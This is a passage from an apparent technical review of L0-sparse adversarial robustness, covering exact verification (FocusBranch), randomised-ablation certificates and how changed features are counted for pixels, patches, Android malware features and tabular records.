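*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can require only some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen set, whereas CoVerD requires all of them to lie inside a block. In the simplest case the set is one pixel, and a single check covers every five-pixel change that includes it, wherever the other four are. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 784 such checks cover every five-pixel change. When a check fails, the verifier requires a second pixel to be among those changed and tries again. FocusBranch can also use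 blocks like CoVerD's, and it samples to decide where to start.

Deng and colleagues tested five-pixel changes on 11 small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They left out images on which the σ-zero attack had already succeeded by changing five pixels or fewer. FocusBranch proved 641 of the remaining 740 cases, compared with 375 for the 2025 version of CoVerD and 100 for the original. Part of this gain comes from running many checks at once on a graphics processor. That probably explains much of the improvement on convolutional networks, where FocusBranch seldom used its new way of grouping changes.

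Network size still severely limits what verifiers can prove. Most of the networks had between 384 and 4,852 neurons. On the largest, which had 34,688 neurons, Deng and colleagues tried only three-pixel changes, and FocusBranch proved 8 of 9 cases within an hour each. The number of changed pixels is also a severe limit. On the 11 smaller networks, the share of cases proved fell from 87% at five pixels to 57% at six. The robustness score for the distilled MNIST network in 2015 was about 108 pixels, far more than any of these verifiers could confirm.

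### Hiding most of the image

Randomised ablation works with much larger networks, because the proof does not depend on what happens inside them. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) make many copies of an image and hide all but a few randomly chosen pixels in each. A network trained on such images classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the label. If an attacker changes only a few pixels, those pixels are all hidden in most copies, so most votes stay the same.

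Let the image have $d$ pixels, let each copy keep $m$ of them, and let the attacker change $k$. There are $\binom{d}{m}$ ways to choose the pixels to keep, and $\binom{d-k}{m}$ of these avoid every changed pixel. The share of copies that the attacker can affect is therefore

$$q_k = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-k}{m}}{\binom{d}{m}}$$

Let $p$ be the winning class's share of the votes. In the worst case, every copy the attacker can affect had voted for the winner and now votes for the same rival. The winner still keeps at least $p - q_k$ of the votes, so the label survives if

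$$p - q_k > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For MNIST, Levine and Feizi's best version kept 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy. One changed pixel then affects 45/784, or 5.7%, of the copies. Eight changed pixels affect 37.8%, which is less than eight times as many because some copies contain more than one of them. The winning label therefore needs more than 87.8% of the votes to be safe against eight changes. Twelve changes would affect 51% of the copies, which is too many even if the vote was unanimous, so with 45 pixels kept the method can prove robustness to at most 11 changes.

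There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi classify 10,000 random ones and use a cautious statistical estimate of $p$. Each certificate therefore holds with at least 95% confidence.

Keeping more pixels makes the voting classifier more accurate but also lets each changed pixel affect more copies. On MNIST, the results were:

| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified changes |
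|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

The median counts a misclassified image as below zero. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 7 pixels, with 78% accuracy compared with an ordinary network's 93%. On ImageNet, the best median was 16 pixels, with 61% accuracy compared with an ordinary network's 76%.

The ImageNet version kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels, so the formula limits its certificates to 34 changes. Among the 61% of images certified for the correct class, the median was 33. For many of these images, the number of pixels kept must have limited the certificate more than the votes did, so the images may be more robust than their certificates show.

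A method developed at the same time gave pixels random values instead of hiding them. Levine and Feizi calculate that it certified a median of 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to the fact that the network can recognise hidden pixels as missing but can't tell a random value from a real one.

*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) also shows the trade-off between accuracy and certified changes. It uses random flips to certify classifiers that describe an image with a list of human-readable concepts. Flipping more concepts could lower accuracy while raising the number of concept changes the certificate covered.

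All of these certificates apply to the voting classifier. They don't show how many changes the underlying network would resist if it saw the whole image once, as it would in normal use. Ablation therefore builds a classifier with a known lower bound, while exact verification can measure the robustness of an existing one.

### Proofs and attacks on the same network

Deng and colleagues ran σ-zero before their verifier, so their results show how far apart the two bounds are. The table covers two MNIST networks, each tested on 100 digits. The fully connected network classified 99 of them correctly and the convolutional one 94. "Unbroken" digits are those on which σ-zero found no adversarial sample within the limit, and "proven" digits are those for which FocusBranch proved that none exists:

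| Changed pixels | Fully connected, unbroken | Fully connected, proven | Convolutional, unbroken | Convolutional, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 84 | 84 |
| 4 | 82 | 81 | 74 | 74 |
| 5 | 68 | 47 | 67 | 67 |
| 6 | 59 | 13 | 62 | 55 |

On the convolutional network, the attack and the proofs agree completely up to five pixels, which gives exact minima for many digits. Ten digits can be misclassified after a four-pixel change but not after any three-pixel change, so their minimum is four pixels. Another seven have a minimum of five, and at least five others have a minimum of six.

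The agreement is also good evidence that the attack is effective. Across the 11 smaller networks, σ-zero failed to break 849 cases at four pixels, and FocusBranch proved 839 of them robust, so the attack missed at most 10. σ-zero may not do as well on large networks or on defences that mask gradients.

A weak proof can make a network look less robust than it is, the opposite of the error a weak attack causes. At six pixels, FocusBranch proved 55 digits robust on the convolutional network but only 13 on the fully connected one. The σ-zero attack left 62 and 59 digits unbroken, so the two networks could be almost equally robust. The low count may only mean that the verifier ran out of time.

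The two bounds together can sometimes rank the networks with certainty. The fully connected network kept the correct label on more of the 100 digits than the convolutional network did with three pixels changed (91 against 84) and with four (at least 81 against 74). With five, the count is between 47 and 68 for the fully connected network and 67 for the convolutional one, so the order is unknown.

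The proofs also give a lower bound on the average minimum perturbation, which is the sum of the shares of digits that survive 0, 1, 2 and more changes. The 91 digits that survive three changes on the fully connected network also survive one and two. Adding up the proven counts gives

$$\frac{99 + 91 + 91 + 91 + 81 + 47 + 13}{99} \approx 5.2$$

The average for the 99 correctly classified digits is therefore at least about 5.2 pixels. It could be much higher, because the sum doesn't count survival of seven or more changes.

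The gap was wider for randomised ablation. Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier with a method that needs no gradients, and the median attack changed 31 pixels, compared with a median certificate of 8. They counted an attack as successful even if it only made the classifier abstain because the vote was too close. The two medians suggest that the true minimum for a typical digit is between 9 and 31 pixels, although the attack covered only 275 digits.

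Levine and Feizi's certificate of 8 pixels should be compared with the 31 pixels that the attack needed on their own classifier. They argue that the certificate is tight because 8 is close to 9, the median that the same attack needed on an ordinary network, but that network is a different classifier. Because their classifier kept 45 pixels, the certificate could not have exceeded 11, however robust the classifier was.

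## What counts as one feature

The number of changed features depends on what counts as one feature. The choice hardly matters on MNIST, where each pixel has a single brightness value. But a colour pixel has three values, a category in a customer record may take up several entries in the network's input, and one addition to an app can switch on many features at once.

### Pixels or colour values

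JSMA counts each colour value separately, so changing the red, green and blue of one pixel counts as three changes. Carlini and Wagner normally count the pixel once if any of its values differ. They object that it isn't meaningful to imagine an attacker who can change one colour of a pixel but not the others. Their objection is convincing for a sticker, which covers all three colours. Someone editing an image file could change red alone, but would have little reason to leave green and blue unchanged.

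An attack that changes $p$ pixels changes between $p$ and $3p$ colour values. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values, so the percentage of changed pixels can be up to three times the percentage of changed values. The 2015 robustness score for the distilled CIFAR-10 network was 2.56%, or about 79 colour values. These could lie in as few as 27 pixels (2.6% of the image) or as many as 79 (7.7%).

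Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, report both counts for several attacks. Their own attack, ATOS, has one version that minimises colour values and another that minimises pixels. They compared it with PGD0 and with the Gradual Sparse Attack, which starts with a dense perturbation and thins it out. On a CIFAR-10 network, with any wrong class accepted, the results were:

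| Attack | Changed pixels | Changed colour values | Share of pixels | Share of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 7 | 21 | 0.68% | 0.68% |
| Gradual Sparse Attack | 15 | 21 | 1.46% | 0.68% |
| ATOS, by colour value | 10 | 14 | 0.98% | 0.46% |
| ATOS, by pixel | 6 | 18 | 0.59% | 0.59% |

PGD0 and the Gradual Sparse Attack change the same number of colour values, but one changes twice as many pixels as the other. The ranking of the two versions of ATOS reverses depending on whether colour values or pixels are counted.

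The choice of unit can also change which of two networks looks more robust. Heshmati and colleagues attacked ResNet152, a convolutional ImageNet network, and ViT-S16, a vision transformer, targeting each image's least likely class. The lowest count from any of the four attacks was 691 colour values for ResNet152 and 631 for the transformer, which makes ResNet152 look slightly more robust. In pixels, the lowest counts were 396 and 501, which makes the transformer look more robust. All four counts are upper bounds on the fewest changes needed, and the gap in colour values is small.

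### Percentages and image size

Dividing the number of changed features by the total number of features doesn't make results comparable across images of different sizes. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 48 pixels to fool their ImageNet network and 8.5 to fool their MNIST network, so by count the ImageNet network was almost six times as hard to fool. But those pixels made up 0.05% of an ImageNet image and 1.1% of an MNIST image, so by percentage it was about twenty times as easy to fool. Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing such results directly, since their ImageNet images have 114 times as many pixels.

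Suppose someone enlarges every MNIST digit to 56 by 56 by turning each pixel into a two-by-two block of identical pixels, then builds two classifiers that label each enlarged digit as the original network labelled the small one. The first passes only the top left pixel of each block to the original network. An attacker needs as many changes as before, but the percentage of pixels changed falls to a quarter of its former value. The second passes the average of each block. Turning one of the original network's inputs from black to white now takes four changes, so the count rises while the percentage stays the same.

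The denominator is even less informative for sparse data. The 20 additions that Grosse and colleagues allowed per Android app are 0.004% of their 545,333 features, but they would enlarge the average malicious app's list of 62 features by a third. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, explain that later detectors often keep only 10,000 features, so the same 20 additions would be 0.2%. On their dataset, a vocabulary of this size contained a median of only 28% of an app's features in the training year, and adding a feature outside the vocabulary changes the app without increasing the number of changed features.

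### Patches as units

To tell a solid patch from the same number of scattered pixels, ATOS counts groups of colour values. If $g$ stands for a group, the attack penalises

$$\sum_g \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i \in g} \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

When $\sigma$ is small, a group adds almost 1 to the total if any value in it has clearly changed, and 0 if none has. Treating each colour value as its own group gives the ordinary count, and grouping the three colour values of each pixel gives the pixel count. For patches, the groups are overlapping square windows.

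Overlapping windows favour changes that lie close together, because these affect fewer windows in total. If an 8-by-8-pixel window starts at every possible position, a pixel far enough from the edge lies in 64 windows. Two such pixels side by side affect 72 windows between them, while two distant ones affect 128.

ATOS starts with a large $\sigma$, which makes the penalty bowl-shaped, and usually halves it every 200 steps. At the end, it rounds the image to the 256 brightness levels of an image file, which sets the smallest changes to exactly zero. If the network still doesn't give the image the intended label, the attack puts more weight on misclassification and starts again.

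On the CIFAR-10 network, the patch version changed 15 pixels and the pixel version changed 6. Those 15 pixels touched 146 of the 8 by 8 windows, whereas six widely scattered pixels could touch 384. On ResNet152, another patch attack, GSE, changed fewer pixels than ATOS (558 against 666) but touched more windows (1,392 against 998). GSE also failed on 1.6% of the images.

Counting windows suits a sticker better than counting pixels, but the window size is another arbitrary choice, and a different size would give the same image a different score. Heshmati and colleagues used 4-by-4 windows to craft their CIFAR-10 patches and 8-by-8 windows to score them.

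### Features that are either on or off

Yes/no features seem to suit L0 best. Grosse and colleagues used such features in a 2016 experiment on Android malware. They trained their networks on a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and adapted JSMA to this data. At each step the attack picked the absent feature with the largest derivative for the "benign" class, switched it on and recomputed the derivatives. An absent feature can always change from 0 to 1, so the attack avoids JSMA's problem of picking pixels whose values can hardly change.

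Grosse and colleagues chose their cap of 20 additions so that an average malicious app would end up with 82 features, just inside the range of ordinary malware. The average number of additions was generally higher where the attack failed more often. It was 11.5 on the network with the highest success rate (84%) and 17.8 on the one with the lowest (35%). Counting each failure as about 20 additions would produce this pattern, but Grosse and colleagues don't specify how they counted failures.

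This measure counts changes to a list of features, and some lists don't correspond to any working app. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists, from the problem space, which contains the real files. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes a region of the feature space that no change to a program can reach.

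Changing a real file also adds features that the attacker didn't choose, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, a call to a system function may require valid parameters and supporting code, which can switch on other features. If an attacker adds three features and each brings ten others, the L0 distance is 33, although the attacker chose only three of them. The extra features can help or hurt the attack, because the attacker didn't use the gradient to select them.

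The number of changed features can therefore understate or overstate the difficulty of an attack. A feature-space attack may use feature lists that no real file can produce, so the true minimum number of changed features may be higher than the attack's count. But making the changes may take much less work than the count suggests.

Pierazzi and colleagues found evidence of the second error. They tested a linear malware detector and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Against both detectors, they could turn every malicious app their software managed to process into a working app that evaded detection. Evading the hardened detector required adding more features, but the finished apps differed little in size and other general statistics. They conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by the size of the feature change overestimates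 the value of the hardening.

### Words, records and unequal costs

For text, the unit could be a letter, a word or a position. If a filter records only which words occur, adding a word changes one feature and replacing a word changes two. If its features are the words at each position, inserting a word at the start shifts all the others and changes almost every feature. Edit distance avoids this by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Pierazzi and colleagues list it as one way to keep an altered text close to the original.

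Counting changed features raises a similar problem for records in a table. A network usually receives a category such as marital status as several 0/1 entries, exactly one of which is 1. Changing "single" to "married" flips two entries, although only one fact has changed. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) treats all the entries of a category as one feature.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* gives age and blood type as examples of features that can't change at all. Other features can change only if another feature changes too. In a set of bank records that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, if the bank has never contacted a client before, the outcome of the previous campaign must be "unknown". Raising the number of earlier contacts from 0 to 1 without changing the outcome creates an impossible record, so the smallest valid change alters two features. *Insights*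 reports that researchers enforce such dependencies less often than any other kind of constraint.

If changes differ in cost, a weighted count can replace L0:

$$\min_\delta \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[\delta_i \neq 0] \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x + \delta \in V$$

Here $c_i$ is the penalty for changing feature $i$, and $V$ is the set of records that could exist. A feature that can't change has an infinite penalty. If every penalty is 1 and $V$ contains every record whose values are within the legal range, the formula gives the ordinary L0 minimum.

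Weights can reverse the ranking of two models. Take two invented models that both reject the same loan application:

| | Cheapest changes that lead to approval | L0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Phone type, loan purpose and payment date, at €5 each | 3 | €15 |
| Model B | Savings balance, at €400 | 1 | €400 |

Model A looks three times as robust as model B by L0, but it costs the applicant far less to fool. If changing the applicant's age were the only way to fool model B, its L0 minimum would still be 1, even though the applicant could not make that change at any cost.

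Giving features different penalties for being changed also makes the exact minimum harder to find. Even for a linear classifier, sorting the features by their effect is no longer enough, because the attacker has to find the set with the lowest total penalty whose combined effect is large enough. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, although computers solve many practical cases quickly.

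Someone also has to decide how hard each feature is to change. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe earlier work that did this by hand, which requires an expert for each new dataset. Their attack instead limits how far each numerical feature can move relative to its range, then reduces the number of changed features by freezing the least useful one after each round, as in Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. On three datasets with 10 to 13 features, successful and valid attacks changed 15 to 30% of the features on average, or roughly two to four. Freezing had removed up to half of the changes.

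### Whether few changes go unnoticed

Turning one black pixel white in the corner of a digit image gives an L0 distance of 1, the lowest possible for any change, yet anyone can see it. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network give images any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel's values, a difference of one brightness level in 255. The changes were invisible, even though they could affect the entire image.

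Keeping changes faint usually requires more of them. When Heshmati and colleagues added a penalty on the largest change, the pixel version of ATOS had to change 48 pixels instead of 6 on the CIFAR-10 network, with the largest change averaging about 8 brightness levels. On ResNet152 it had to change 739 pixels instead of 98.

### Whether L0 describes a real attacker

The best argument for L0 is that each additional change gives the attacker more work and more chances to break something. In support of this, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that changing fewer features made the resulting record more likely to be valid, even when their attack ignored the dependencies between features. They also tried to make the attack's suggested changes to 11 real phishing pages. Minimising the number of changes alone worked at least as well as minimising it while also enforcing dependencies that software had learned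 from the data. The sample was very small, but the test used real files.

L0 is also easy to standardise. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware-detection contest that tested detectors after 25, 50 and 100 feature changes and chose the winner by the result at 100. A separate track used real app files with the same limit of 100.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, also count changed yes/no features. One defence had kept the success rate of 15 earlier gradient attacks below 17%, with no limit on the number of changes. Their new attack succeeded against it 36% of the time with fewer than 10 changes and 90% of the time with up to 50. Counting changes can thus expose a weak defence even if the count doesn't represent any particular attacker. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi worked only in the feature space, though, so their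 results don't show how many of these changes a real app could contain.

The case against L0 is stronger where changes take little effort or come in groups. For network traffic, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) warns that the best real attack may not correspond to the features that a feature-space attack selects. For Android apps, *DroidBreaker* (2026) goes further, arguing that an altered app doesn't strictly have to look inconspicuous, which removes one of the main reasons to keep the number of changes low.

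A malware author who can keep adding harmless material isn't limited to 20 or 100 features. Herzog and colleagues compare this to spammers, who were adding words from legitimate email to their messages more than twenty years ago. Many detectors add up the evidence from all features, so enough harmless ones can outweigh the malicious ones. Herzog and colleagues instead keep the strongest signal of each kind and design the detector so that adding a feature can never lower the final score. If it catches a malicious app, it will still catch that app after any number of additions.

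For an attacker who can only add features, the minimum number of changes is then infinite. Earlier detectors with this property caught noticeably less malware, but Herzog and colleagues report that theirs matches the best ordinary detectors. None of the five families of attacks they tried evaded it. They left out attackers who remove or disguise features, for whom the minimum could still be one.
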